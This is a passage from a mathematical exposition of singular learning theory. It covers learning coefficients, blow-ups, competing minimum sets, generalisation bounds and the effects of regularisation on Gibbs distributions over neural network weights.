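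Where the density is close to 1/|u|, every factor of ten in distance from the crossing contains the same share of the probability, so at large β, log(1/r) is spread almost evenly between 0 and ¼ log β. The limit theorem is correct here, but at any realistic temperature the distribution looks like a broad cross with a dense centre.

β times the mean loss also converges slowly to its limit of ½. Differentiating the logarithm of the formula for Z gives about ½ − 1/(log β + 1.50), which is 0.34 at β = 100 and 0.43 at β = 10⁶. For the hyperbola uv = 1, β times the mean loss is already 0.51 at β = 100.

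### The learning coefficient and its multiplicity

Let v(ε) be the prior probability of the region where L ≤ L* + ε. Integration by parts turns the partition function into an average of this volume:

Z(β) exp(βL*) = β ∫ exp(−βε) v(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to infinity.

Only the behaviour of v near ε = 0 matters at large β. Suppose that, as ε goes to zero,

v(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. The integral then gives Z(β) ≈ C Γ(λ + 1) exp(−βL*) β^(−λ) (log β)^(m−1), and therefore

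F(β) = βL* + λ log β − (m − 1) log log β + O(1).

A regular minimum set has λ = c/2 and m = 1. For the crossing lines, Levine computes the volume for weights in the square [−1, 1]². The region where u²v² ≤ ε is a neighbourhood of the axes with area of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2. The exponent is the same as for a single line, and the crossing adds only the logarithmic factor.

The one-weight loss θ⁴ is degenerate in another way, because its second derivative is zero at its only minimiser. The region θ⁴ ≤ ε has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼ and m = 1, and Z(β) ≈ 1.81 π(0) β^(−1/4). Up to a factor of ½, this loss arises from the network f(x) = θ²x with label 0. The distribution concentrates around the minimiser at the rate β^(−1/4), and the mean loss is about T/4 instead of the usual T/2.

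One can also read λ and m from the zeta function of the loss,

ζ(s) = ∫ (L(θ) − L*)^s π(θ) dθ.

The integral converges when the real part of s is positive, and analytic continuation extends it to the rest of the complex plane, except at isolated poles on the negative real axis. The pole nearest zero is at −λ, and its order is m. To see why, write the integral as ∫ ε^s dv(ε). If v(ε) = Cε^λ up to some ε₀, the result contains the factor 1/(s + λ). For the crossing lines with a uniform prior on [−1, 1]², the integral factorises:

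ζ(s) = 2^(−s) ∫₀¹ u^(2s) du ∫₀¹ v^(2s) dv = 2^(−s) / (2s + 1)².

Both factors have a pole at −½, so the pole there is double. For θ⁴ on [−1, 1], the zeta function is 1/(4s + 1), with a simple pole at −¼.

These expansions hold if the loss is real-analytic (a convergent power series represents it near every point) and the prior is smooth and positive on a compact region. Then λ is a positive rational number and m is an integer between 1 and d. A loss that is only smooth may have no such exponent. For example, if L(θ) = exp(−1/θ²), the region L ≤ ε has half-width 1/√(log(1/ε)), so Z falls more slowly than any negative power of β.

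A ReLU network is not analytic at its kinks, but its squared loss is a polynomial inside each region with a fixed pattern of active units, and polynomial inequalities define these regions. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) defines λ for analytic functions on compact regions of this kind. One can therefore find λ and m for each region separately, and the region with the smallest λ dominates Z. If several regions share that λ, those with the largest m dominate.

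### Resolution of singularities

The zeta function of the crossing lines was easy to compute because u²v² is a product of powers of the coordinates. A theorem of Hironaka guarantees that every analytic loss takes this form after a suitable change of variables. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, states the version that singular learning theory uses. Near any minimiser there are new coordinates, possibly on several overlapping charts, in which L − L* equals a non-zero function times t₁^(k₁) ⋯ t_d^(k_d), and the volume element equals a non-zero function times |t₁^(h₁) ⋯ t_d^(h_d)|. The zeta function then splits into one-dimensional integrals of |tᵢ|^(kᵢs + hᵢ), each with a pole at −(hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ. So

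λ = min over i of (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ,

where the minimum also runs over all charts, and m is the largest number of indices in one chart that attain it at the same point.

The basic change of variables is the blow-up, which replaces a point by the set of directions through it. The crossing lines don't need one, since k = (2, 2) and h = (0, 0) already give λ = ½ twice. Doing it anyway shows how the calculation goes:

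1. Use the slope w = v/u as a coordinate, so v = uw. The chart with |w| ≤ 1 covers the half of the square where |v| ≤ |u|.
2. The loss becomes ½u⁴w², and the area element du dv becomes |u| du dw.
3. The coordinate u has k = 4 and h = 1, which gives (1 + 1)/4 = ½. The coordinate w has k = 2 and h = 0, which also gives ½.
4. The other half of the square has a second chart, with u = vw, and the same exponents. Hence λ = ½ and m = 2, as before.

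In the new coordinates, the line u = 0 corresponds to the origin. Its exponent equals that of the axis w = 0, and this equality produces the logarithm.

The tie disappears when three lines cross at the origin, as they do for the loss ½u²v²(u − v)². The same substitution turns this loss into ½u⁶w²(1 − w)². The variable u then gives 2/6 = ⅓ and the lines w = 0 and w = 1 give ½ each, so λ = ⅓ and m = 1. The partition function falls as β^(−1/3), and the probability of being farther than δ from the crossing falls slowly, as β^(−1/6)/δ.

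For a regular minimum, u² + v² becomes u²(1 + w²), and u gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 = d/2.

Kurumadani's definition and the algorithm below are constructive in principle, but nobody can carry out the resolution for networks of realistic size. Ferry and colleagues quote two rules that help when the loss combines a function of one group of weights with a function of a separate group. If the loss is the sum of the two functions, their values of λ add and the combined multiplicity is m₁ + m₂ − 1. If the loss is their product, its λ is the smaller of the two values, and when the values are equal the multiplicities add. The product rule gives λ = ½ and m = 2 for u²v².

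### Bounds from the codimension and the Hessian

The codimension gives an upper bound on λ, even when the normal Hessian is singular. Suppose M contains a smooth patch of codimension c, where the prior is positive and the second derivatives of the loss are at most A. On the patch the loss equals L* and its gradient is zero, so at distance t from the patch the loss is at most L* + At²/2. The region L ≤ L* + ε therefore contains every point within √(2ε/A) of the patch. The prior probability of this tube is at least a constant times ε^(c/2), and v(ε) is at least as large, so λ ≤ c/2.

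The patch with the largest dimension gives the tightest upper bound on λ. A single point is a patch of codimension d, so λ ≤ d/2 always holds.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved a lower bound on λ. At any local minimiser of an analytic loss, the local coefficient λ, computed with a prior that covers only a small neighbourhood of that point, is at least half the rank of the Hessian. Their proof separates the directions in which the loss is quadratic, each of which contributes ½ to λ, from the rest, whose contribution cannot be negative. If the normal Hessian is positive definite, its rank is c and both the upper and lower bounds equal c/2. At the crossing of the two lines, the rank is 0 and the bounds show only that λ is between 0 and ½.

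A squared loss with an exact fit allows a sharper upper bound. Suppose J has constant rank ρ along a patch of codimension c. The outputs change at first order in ρ normal directions and only at second order in the other c − ρ, so in suitable coordinates the loss grows no faster than the fourth power in those other directions. Each of them contributes at most ¼ to λ, so λ ≤ ρ/2 + (c − ρ)/4 = (c + ρ)/4. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves a bound of this form for networks with power activations, with c replaced by the number of weights minus the dimension of the network's symmetry group.

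Exceptional labels can also raise λ. This happens for f(x) = (u² + v² + w²)x with the single example x = 1. If the label is positive, the minimisers form a sphere and λ = ½. At label 0 the only minimiser is the origin, and the loss is half the fourth power of the distance from it, so the volume is of order ε^(3/4) and λ = ¾. At a negative label the network cannot fit the example, the loss is quadratic around the origin in all three weights, and λ = 3/2. For exact fits, the prior density A₁(y) of the outputs at the labels is positive and finite in the regular case, infinite where crossings lower λ or add a logarithm, and zero at label 0 in this example.

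### Pieces that compete

When M consists of several pieces, each contributes its own power of β to Z. If the normal Hessians are positive definite, the piece of largest dimension dominates Z as β → ∞, but degenerate directions can make a lower-dimensional piece dominate instead. *Laplace Asymptotics Near Stratified Minimum Sets* (Ievlev, 2026) gives a general way to compare the pieces. A stratified set is a finite union of smooth pieces of various dimensions, such as a surface together with its edges and corners.

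Each piece has coordinates p along it and t across it, with each tᵢ rescaled by its own power of β. If the loss grows as |tᵢ|^kᵢ in direction i, the exponent of the piece is the sum of 1/kᵢ over i. By the global theorem, the smallest exponent determines Z, and the coefficients of all pieces with this exponent add up.

In one of Ievlev's three-dimensional examples, M consists of a circle and an isolated point. The loss is quadratic in the two directions normal to the circle, so the circle's exponent is 1. At the point, the loss grows as the eighth power in all three directions, so the point's exponent is ⅜. The partition function is therefore of order β^(−3/8), and the limiting distribution puts all its mass on the point.

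The case of a tie comes from a robot arm rather than a neural network. The arm moves in a plane and has three links, of lengths 2, 1 and 2. The state is the three joint angles, two of which have limits. The energy is half the squared distance between the arm's tip and a target, and β is the precision of the measured tip position. The angles that put the tip exactly on the target form a curve and one isolated configuration, in which both limited joints are at a limit.

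The loss is quadratic in the two directions across the curve, which gives the exponent ½ + ½ = 1. At the isolated configuration it is quadratic in one direction and quartic in two, so the exponent is also ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. Under a flat prior, the coefficients are (π/2) log 3 for the curve and (π/4) log 3 for the isolated configuration, where π is the number. Because the exponents are equal, the limiting distribution puts one third of its probability on the isolated configuration and spreads the rest along the curve. A method that sampled only the curve would miss that third at every low temperature.

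Like Hwang's theorem, this one requires a compact M and a positive margin in the loss away from it, and the integral must converge at some finite β. The most demanding requirement is to supply a finite set of pieces and charts that assign almost every nearby point to exactly one piece, and to check that the rescaled loss converges. Ievlev does not claim that every stratified set has such charts. But the loss need not be analytic or even differentiable, and the theorem gives the coefficient as well as the exponent.

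Crossings are a borderline case. For the two axes, one can assign each point to the nearer axis, so that the slice across the horizontal axis at (u, 0) runs from −|u| to |u|. The slices shrink to nothing at the origin, which the theory allows, but the coefficient 1/|u| is not integrable, which it does not. Ievlev handles this situation with a model loss, u^p s² + |s|^(2k), where k > 1, u > 0 is the distance along M from the exceptional point and s is the displacement across M. The result depends on p:

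- If p < 2, the slice coefficients are integrable, and Z has the regular order β^(−1/2).
- If p = 2, Z is of order β^(−1/2) log β, with a factor (k − 1)/(2k) in front of the logarithm.
- If p > 2, the neighbourhood of the exceptional point dominates, and the exponent is (k − 1)/(kp) + 1/(2k), which is below ½.

For two crossing lines, p = 2 and k = 2, so the factor (k − 1)/(2k) is ¼, which is the share of each half-axis in the calculation above. For three crossing lines, p = 4 and k = 3, and the formula gives ⅙ + ⅙ = ⅓, which agrees with the blow-up.

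### Fixed data and growing data

Two limits send the exponent βL to infinity. In the first, the training set is fixed and β grows, so L does not change and the volume near its minimum determines λ. In the second, β is fixed and the number of examples n grows. L is a sum over examples, so it changes with each new one, but L/n approaches the population loss, the expected loss on a fresh example. The volume near the minimum of the population loss then determines λ.

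Most of the published theory concerns growing n. Its central result is due to Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, the study of models whose optimal parameters are not isolated points with a positive definite Hessian. Levine states the theorem as follows. Let K(θ) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the data to the model's distribution at weights θ, and suppose that some weights make it zero. Suppose also that K is analytic, that the weights lie in a compact region with a positive prior, and that near the optimal weights the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio is at most a constant times K. Then minus the log evidence for n independent examples is

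F_n = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

where Sₙ is the average of minus the log-probability that the true distribution gives to the data, O_p(1) stands for a random term that stays bounded in probability, and λ and m come from the volume of the region K ≤ ε. The same λ controls prediction. If one averages the model's predictions over the posterior, their expected divergence from the true distribution is λ/n plus smaller terms.

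The condition on the mean square allows K to replace the random training loss because it keeps the difference between that loss and its mean to order √(nK). The posterior concentrates where nK is of order 1, so the difference there is also of order 1 and affects only the bounded term. For a tempered posterior with a fixed β other than 1, *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* quotes the corresponding expansion with the same λ and m.

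The six-weight student a₁exp(w₁·x) + a₂exp(w₂·x) from the teacher–student example has different coefficients in the two limits. In the limit of growing n, with labels that are the outputs of the one-unit teacher ā exp(w̄·x) plus Gaussian noise, the zero set of the population loss consists of the two planes and the line where the student equals the teacher.

- On a plane, four normal directions are quadratic, so the local λ is 2.
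- On the line, three normal directions are quadratic and two are quartic, so λ = 3/2 + 2/4 = 2 again.
- At a point where they meet, say where a₂ = 0 and w₁ = w₂ = w̄, use the coordinates A = a₁ + a₂, W = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)/A and η = w₂ − w₁. The student's output is approximately exp(W·x)(A + ½a₂(η·x)²), so the loss is comparable to (A − ā)² + |W − w̄|² + a₂²|η|⁴. The first two terms contribute 3/2. The factors a₂² and |η|⁴ each have coefficient ½, because η is two-dimensional, so their product contributes ½ with multiplicity 2.

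The population loss therefore has λ = 2 and m = 2, and the probability concentrates at the meeting points at a logarithmic rate, as it does for the crossing lines.

Next we hold the noisy data fixed and let β grow. With n ≤ 5 examples, the labels are regular with probability one, so if the student can fit them, M has codimension n and λ = n/2. This is 3/2 for three examples, below the population value, and 5/2 for five, above it. With more than six examples, the student generally cannot fit the noise. If its best weights are then isolated points with a positive definite Hessian, λ = 3, the largest value possible with six weights. The fixed-data and population coefficients can differ far more in a large network. The fixed-data coefficient is nk/2 for almost all labels that the network can fit, however simple the true function is, whereas the population coefficient does not depend on n.

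Both limits are correct, and they apply at different temperatures. Let the two-weight network see n examples with x = 1 whose labels are pure noise of variance σ². Up to a constant, the loss is n(uv − b)²/2, where b is the average label, typically of size σ/√n. At fixed data b is almost surely non-zero, so M is a hyperbola, and as β grows

F(β) − βL* ≈ ½ log(βn/2π) − log(K₀(|b|)/π).

Here m = 1 and no log log β appears. But K₀(|b|) is about log(1/|b|), which is roughly ½ log n, so the constant contains the −log log n term from Watanabe's formula.

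The hyperbola and the crossing lines start to give noticeably different Gibbs distributions when βnb² exceeds 1, which happens at about β = 1/σ², the inverse temperature of the Bayesian posterior. As a rule of thumb, the population coefficient describes distributions at or above the noise temperature, and the training-loss coefficient describes those well below it, where the distribution begins to fit the noise.

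### Values for particular networks

Researchers have computed λ exactly for few networks, and nearly all of their results concern the population loss. The simplest cases involve only two weights and their powers. For f(x) = b aᵏ xᵏ with k ≥ 2, which has one hidden unit with activation zᵏ, Graziani finds λ = 1/(2k) and m = 1 when the target function is zero, and λ = ½ for nonzero targets that weights inside the allowed region can produce. At target zero, M is again a pair of crossing lines, but the valley along a = 0 is much wider than the one along b = 0. The slice at height b contributes a term proportional to |b|^(−1/k), which is integrable, so the probability spreads along the line a = 0 instead of concentrating at the crossing. The probability therefore concentrates entirely at a crossing only when the pieces that meet there are closely matched or when their meeting point is itself degenerate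 enough.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the local λ exactly for any polynomial in two weights. The algorithm makes a provably finite sequence of substitutions, then computes λ from the Newton polygon, the convex region above the powers that occur in the polynomial.

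They applied the algorithm to networks with squared activations and a target of zero, in which all layers share one 2 × 2 weight matrix that depends on two parameters. As the depth L rises from 1 to 5, λ falls from ¾ to ¼, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. Each value is ¾ divided by 2^L − 1, because the output is a polynomial of degree 2^L − 1 in the entries of the shared matrix. Deeper networks of this kind are flatter at the origin. Estimates of λ from sampling were too low at every depth.

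Kurumadani gives an upper bound on the local λ for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation that is zero at zero. The bound applies at weights where the surplus hidden units, those beyond what the true function needs, have all their weights at zero. Each weight of the needed units contributes ½ to the bound. Kurumadani describes the surplus units' contribution as a shopping problem in which the number of input-side weights is the budget, the number of output-side weights is the demand, and the orders of the activation's non-zero derivatives at zero are the prices. The surplus units contribute half the number of items one can buy, starting with the cheapest and allowing fractions.

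With one input, one output and the tanh activation, there is one item of each size 1, 3, 5 and so on. With 100 surplus units the capacity is 100, which holds exactly ten items, since 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100. The 200 weights of these units therefore contribute 5 to λ. A single surplus unit gives a capacity of 1, which holds one item, so it contributes ½, as in the crossing-lines network. With one input, the bound matches the previously known exact values. With two or more inputs, it can be too high. For example, for a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and a target of zero, the formula gives 2, but the exact value is 3/2.

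The exact value comes from the theory of matrix factorisation. Suppose that a network multiplies a p × H matrix by an H × p matrix, with H ≤ p, to represent a target of rank R ≤ H. If H + R is even, *PAC-Bayes Bounds* gives

λ = (Hp − HR + pR)/2 − (H − R)²/8, with m = 1.

If H + R is odd, m is 2 and a log log n term appears.

Low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune large models, has the same structure. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains only an added product BA of two thin matrices. Ferry and colleagues replace the surrounding network by its first-order expansion. They then use a covariance matrix, built from the layer's inputs and the gradients that arrive at it, to determine which changes to the adapted matrix alter the outputs. If this covariance is nondegenerate in the relevant low-rank directions, λ equals the value for matrix factorisation. For a rank-8 adapter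 on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix that needs no update, the formula gives 3,992, about half of d/2, which is 8,000.

If some low-rank changes do not affect the outputs, there are additional optimal weights. The product BA can have a different rank at some of them, and Ferry and colleagues show that these weights can determine λ, even if the geometry at the true update suggests another value. The coefficient of an adapter therefore depends on the frozen network around it. In their experiments on multilayer perceptrons and transformers, this covariance varied strongly from layer to layer, but the low-rank directions were not always degenerate when the covariance was. The theory describes the linearised network, so it applies to an actual adapter only while the update is small.

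| Network and target | d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|
| uvx, target 0 | 1 | ½ (m = 2) |
| b a²x², target 0 | 1 | ¼ |
| Two exponential units, one-unit teacher | 3 | 2 (m = 2) |
| 100 tanh units, one input, target 0 (at the origin) | 100 | 5 |
| Rank-8 adapter on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, no update needed | 8,000 | 3,992 |
| Five layers sharing two parameters, target 0 (at the origin) | 1 | 3/124 |

### Generalisation bounds built on λ

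Watanabe's formula for the prediction error is asymptotic, and it holds for a fixed network as n grows. *PAC-Bayes Bounds* replaces it with an inequality at finite n. Let the loss be an average over examples and let β = ωn, with ω below a threshold that depends on the loss. The main assumption is that the loss of each weight vector, measured relative to the best weights, has light tails and a variance at most proportional to its mean. Squared loss with bounded outputs and sub-Gaussian noise satisfies it, as does logistic loss near the optimum under a margin condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess expected loss, averaged over the Gibbs distribution, is then at most

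(κ/n) (λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C),

where κ depends on ω and the loss, and C does not depend on n. The proof bounds the training loss by the population loss and the population loss by the training loss, both on average over distributions of weights. This leaves a partition function of the population loss, whose volume exponent is λ.

For fully connected ReLU networks, the bound holds with λ replaced by half the number of weights and biases in the smaller network that generated the data, whatever the size of the trained network. The result assumes that such a smaller network computes the true function exactly, which is unlikely for real data.

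For factorisation of d₁ × d₂ matrices, the paper gives the constant C as of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm. With H = 8, R = 2 and d₁ = d₂ = 1,000, λ is about 4,990, and λ log n is about 69,000 at n = 10⁶. If the unstated factor in C is 1, C is above 1.8 million. In that case λ determines how the bound changes with n, but C mostly determines its value at any realistic sample size.

Muta and Imaizumi connect λ to non-Bayesian methods. They bound the number of small balls needed to cover the loss functions of all weights near an optimal point, a standard measure of how much a model can overfit. The bound holds only at scales τ above a fixed τ₀ > 0, where it grows like (1 + C/(τ − τ₀)) to the power 2λ for a constant C, so 2λ acts as a dimension.

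None of these bounds covers fixed data with β → ∞. The threshold on ω keeps β at most proportional to n, and the λ in the bounds is that of the population loss.

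## Minimum sets that extend to infinity, and the effect of regularisation

The theorems on the learning coefficient assume a compact region of weights, but many networks have unbounded minimum sets. Multiplying the incoming weights of a hidden ReLU unit by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If M contains a point at which the unit affects the output, it therefore contains a curve that runs to infinity. On the hyperbola uv = 1, the Gaussian prior made this harmless because almost none of its mass lies far from the origin.

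### No prior, no Gibbs distribution

Suppose there is no prior, so that Z(β) is the integral of exp(−βL) over the whole (u, v) plane. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, use the coordinates w = uv, which fixes the function, and a = ½ log|u/v|, which gives the position along the hyperbola. The area element du dv equals dw da, so

Z(β) = 2 ∫ exp(−β(w − 1)²/2) dw × ∫ da,

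where both integrals run from minus to plus infinity and the 2 counts the two signs of u. The second integral is infinite at every β, so no Gibbs distribution exists and cooling does not help. The valley does get narrower farther out, but too slowly: the region where |uv − 1| ≤ δ and u lies between 1 and U has area 2δ log U.

Z is also infinite for every ReLU network with a hidden unit, whatever the data. Let V be the volume of the region where the loss is at most L* + ε, and let a hidden unit have p incoming and q outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones maps the region onto itself and multiplies volumes by 2^(p−q), so V = 2^(p−q)V. If p and q differ, a positive V must therefore be infinite. If they are equal, we can divide the region into bands by the ratio of the unit's incoming norm to its outgoing norm, with band j running from 4^j to 4^(j+1). The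 rescaling maps each band onto the next, so there are infinitely many bands of equal volume, and V is again infinite. Z is at least exp(−β(L* + ε))V, so it is infinite too.

Harel and colleagues confine the weights to a box, which makes Z finite, but the low-temperature limit then depends on the size of the box. If |u| and |v| are at most A, the probability that |u| is between ½ and 2 in this limit is 30% for A = 10, as found earlier, 10% for A = 1,000 and 5% for A = 10⁶.

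### Losses that never reach their infimum

With logistic or cross-entropy loss, M can be empty. In the standard case, described in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026), a linear classifier can separate the data, and the logistic loss approaches zero only as the weights go to infinity along a separating direction.

Take one weight, the input x = 1 and the class +1, so that L(θ) = log(1 + exp(−θ)), with a standard normal prior. For large β the density is nearly proportional to exp(−βe^(−θ) − θ²/2), which peaks at the θ* that solves θ*exp(θ*) = β. This θ* is roughly log β − log log β. A Gaussian approximation around the peak gives

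F(β) ≈ θ*²/2 + θ* + ½ log(1 + θ*).

The leading behaviour is (log β)²/2, since the weight has to travel a distance of about log β and the prior charges half its square. Numerical integration gives the mean weight and F in this table:

| β | Mean weight | log β | F | Three-term formula | (log β)²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 3.44 | 4.61 | 9.78 | 9.86 | 10.60 |
| 10⁴ | 7.28 | 9.21 | 34.43 | 34.44 | 42.42 |
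| 10⁶ | 11.42 | 13.82 | 77.43 | 77.43 | 95.43 |

The three-term formula is accurate from the smallest β, but the leading term alone is still 23% too high at β = 10⁶. No power law fits. In a one-weight model with an analytic loss and a minimiser, β times the mean excess loss tends to at most ½. Here that product is 3.5 at β = 100 and 7.3 at β = 10⁴, and it keeps growing like log β. The prior probability that the loss is below ε is about the chance that a standard Gaussian exceeds log(1/ε). This shrinks faster than any power of ε, so the learning coefficient does not exist.

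The tail of the prior therefore determines how F grows. With the Laplace prior ½exp(−|θ|), F is approximately log(2β), which corresponds to an ordinary power law with λ = 1. With a Cauchy prior, F is only approximately log(π log β). Cheng and colleagues included both priors in their comparison, but in a cold posterior the prior's tail also changes with temperature.

Depth also affects how fast F grows. In a homogeneous network of degree D, multiplying all weights by c multiplies the outputs by c^D, so the weight norm needs to grow only like (log β)^(1/D), and F grows like (log β)^(2/D) under a Gaussian prior. For f(x) = uvx with the same example and standard normal priors, F ≈ log β + ½ log(2π log β). If each weight has prior variance s², the coefficient of log β becomes 1/s². By contrast, for an analytic loss on a compact region with a positive prior, the learning coefficient never depends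 on the prior's width. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) finds the same exponent for training without noise, where the weight norm grows like (log t)^(1/D) with training time t.

In a linear classifier with several weights, the direction of the weight vector also has a limit. The margin is the smallest value of yᵢ θ·xᵢ over the examples, with labels yᵢ = ±1. At large β and a fixed Gaussian prior, the distribution is concentrated near the shortest vector with a margin of about log β. This vector points along the hard-margin separator, the direction with the largest margin per unit length. Its length grows like log β while the fluctuations around it stay constant in size, so the direction converges at a rate of 1/log β.

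Di Gennaro and colleagues instead hold β at 1 and let the prior standard deviation B go to infinity. After division by B, the posterior converges to a standard Gaussian restricted to the cone of separating vectors. Predictions become a vote over all separating directions, weighted by solid angle, and the hard-margin direction is only the most likely one among vectors with a given margin. The result therefore depends on whether one first lowers the temperature or widens the prior.

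### A fixed prior and a fixed penalty

Many papers put the regulariser inside the exponent and use the density exp(−β(L + ρR)) with R(θ) = ½‖θ‖². As β grows with ρ fixed, the distribution concentrates on the minimisers of L + ρR. For the network uv with label 1 and ρ between 0 and 1, these are the two points u = v = ±√(1 − ρ), each with probability ½, and the output is 1 − ρ instead of 1. By contrast, a fixed Gaussian prior of variance s² corresponds to ρ = 1/(βs²), which shrinks as β grows, and the limiting distribution spreads over the whole hyperbola uv = 1.

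Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, note that noise and weight decay by themselves produce a Gaussian that depends only on the product βρ. In an overparameterised regression network, what happens as β → ∞ depends on how this product behaves:

- If ρ is constant, the distribution concentrates on the minimisers of L + ρR, which usually do not fit the data exactly.
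- If ρ → 0 but βρ → ∞, it concentrates on the points of M with the smallest norm.
- If βρ is constant, all of M keeps positive density.
- If βρ → 0, the prior widens without limit and the probability can run off along M.

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) points out that, with Gaussian priors, a cold posterior at any single temperature is also a tempered posterior with a different prior variance. The two differ as the temperature changes, because the cold posterior keeps the penalty fixed while the tempered posterior keeps the prior fixed.

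The most probable single weight vector does not show this difference. Hodgkinson and colleagues prove that under a fixed prior, any limit as β → ∞ of the vectors that maximise exp(−βL)π is an interpolator with the smallest possible R = −log π, provided R is bounded below. To see why, let θ_β be such a maximiser, let θ* be an interpolator of least R, and assume that a constant has been added to R so that it is never negative. Then βL(θ_β) + R(θ_β) ≤ R(θ*), so the loss of θ_β is at most R(θ*)/β and its R never exceeds R(θ*). On the hyperbola the peaks therefore move to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), although a draw from the distribution can land far from both. Training to the peak with weight decay 1/(βs²) approaches a least-norm solution as β grows, but the Gibbs distribution does not concentrate there.

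### Temperature to zero first

Portilheiro and colleagues ask what distribution over functions remains when the penalty goes to zero. If the loss depends on the weights only through the function f, as ℓ(f), the density over functions is proportional to

exp(−βℓ(f)) Z_α(f), with α = βρ,

where Z_α(f) is the volume of all weights that represent f, each weighted by exp(−αR). (Up to normalisation this is the output density A₁ of the coarea argument, with functions in place of training outputs.) For the network uv = w it is 2K₀(α|w|), with the Bessel function K₀ from before.

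If the temperature goes to zero first, α goes to infinity and K₀(α|w|) decays like exp(−α|w|), where |w| is the smallest value of R on the hyperbola uv = w. The distribution therefore concentrates on the minimisers of ℓ(w) + ρ|w|. If ρ then goes to zero, the limit is the minimiser of ℓ with the smallest |w|.

With several coefficients, regularisation selects among the functions that fit the data. A diagonal network computes f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ with wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and the effective penalty is Σ|wᵢ|. For the single example x = (1, 2), y = 2, the interpolators satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. Among these, the penalty is smallest at w = (0, 1), where the output does not depend on the first input, whereas the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.4, 0.8). With D factors per coefficient, the penalty becomes (D/2)Σ|wᵢ|^(2/D), which favours sparse solutions more strongly.

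In a two-layer linear network f(x) = UVᵀx with square matrices, the effective penalty on W = UVᵀ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which tends to produce low-rank matrices. For a given W, the factors have the least norm when they are balanced, meaning UᵀU = VᵀV. Lindsey and Menon prove that, at any depth, the least-norm factorisations of a full-rank product are exactly the balanced ones. These form a compact set even though the set of all factorisations is unbounded. If a Gaussian prior on the factors is conditioned on their product and then narrowed, the limit is uniform on that compact set.

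### Regularisation to zero first

As ρ tends to zero with β fixed, α becomes small and K₀(α|w|) is close to log(1/α) + 0.12 − log|w|. The first term grows without bound and does not depend on w, so after normalisation the density of w tends to the one proportional to exp(−βℓ(w)). With label 1 this is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1/β. The product w = uv therefore has a limiting distribution, but the weights u and v do not, because the probability moves off to infinity along the hyperbola.

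Convergence is slow because −log|w| becomes negligible only relative to log(1/α). At α = 10⁻⁶, the factor K₀ is still 17% larger at w = 0.1 than at w = 1.

In general, Portilheiro and colleagues divide Z_α(f) by a growth factor C_α that is common to all functions. They call the logarithm of the limit, log Ω(f), the renormalised entropy. The limiting density is then proportional to exp(−βℓ(f)) Ω(f). For diagonal networks of any width and depth, Ω is constant, so the symmetry creates no preference among functions, whereas the other order of limits selects sparse solutions.

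### Diagonal networks without regularisation

A vanishing penalty is a mathematical device unless it also describes training with no penalty at all. For diagonal networks Portilheiro and colleagues prove that it does. Their theorem covers Langevin dynamics without regularisation at a fixed temperature T > 0, for coefficients wᵢ that are products of at least two weights. The loss ℓ(w) must be twice continuously differentiable, convex, and infinite at infinity. As t grows, the total variation distance between the distribution of the weights at time t and the Gibbs distribution with penalty strength

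ρ_eff(t) ≈ 1/(2t)

goes to zero, where total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distribution of w therefore converges to the one proportional to exp(−ℓ(w)/T).

The strength 1/(2t) comes from diffusion. Noise alone spreads each weight to a variance of s₀² + 2Tt, where s₀² is the initial variance. A Gaussian of that variance is the equilibrium of a penalty of strength T/(s₀² + 2Tt), which approaches 1/(2t). The proof rescales the weights by this growing spread, so that the loss landscape changes ever more slowly, and shows that the relaxation rate stays above a positive constant. Under mild conditions on the starting distribution, the distance is at most a constant times (log t)^(−1/2), so halving the bound requires raising t to the fourth power.

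Simulations agree with the theorem. Portilheiro and colleagues ran 512 copies of a two-coefficient network at T = 0.2 with target (1, −1), up to t = 10⁴. The Bessel formula with the time-dependent strength matched the coefficients once the effect of the initial weights had faded, and by the end the distribution was close to the predicted Gaussian.

### Two entropies for linear networks

For f(x) = UVᵀx with n × n matrices, the renormalised entropy varies with W = UVᵀ. When n = 2, Ω(W) is proportional to the average of 1/‖Wq‖ over all unit vectors q. This average is 1 if both singular values are 1, about 2.4 if they are 1 and 0.1, and about 3.8 if they are 1 and 0.01. For larger n, let k be the integer part of n/2. The average is then over k-dimensional subspaces, and ‖Wq‖ is replaced by the factor by which W scales k-dimensional volume in the subspace, raised to the power n − k. Matrices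 that shrink volume in many of these subspaces gain probability, so the smaller singular values move towards zero.

This preference is weaker than the nuclear norm's. For n = 2, Ω grows only logarithmically near singular matrices, so rank-one matrices still have probability zero. Portilheiro and colleagues also take the limit only for losses that grow at least quadratically in every direction of W, which excludes data that do not determine W. With a squared error against a full target matrix, the minimiser is unique, and the entropy affects only the fluctuations around it, which vanish as β grows.

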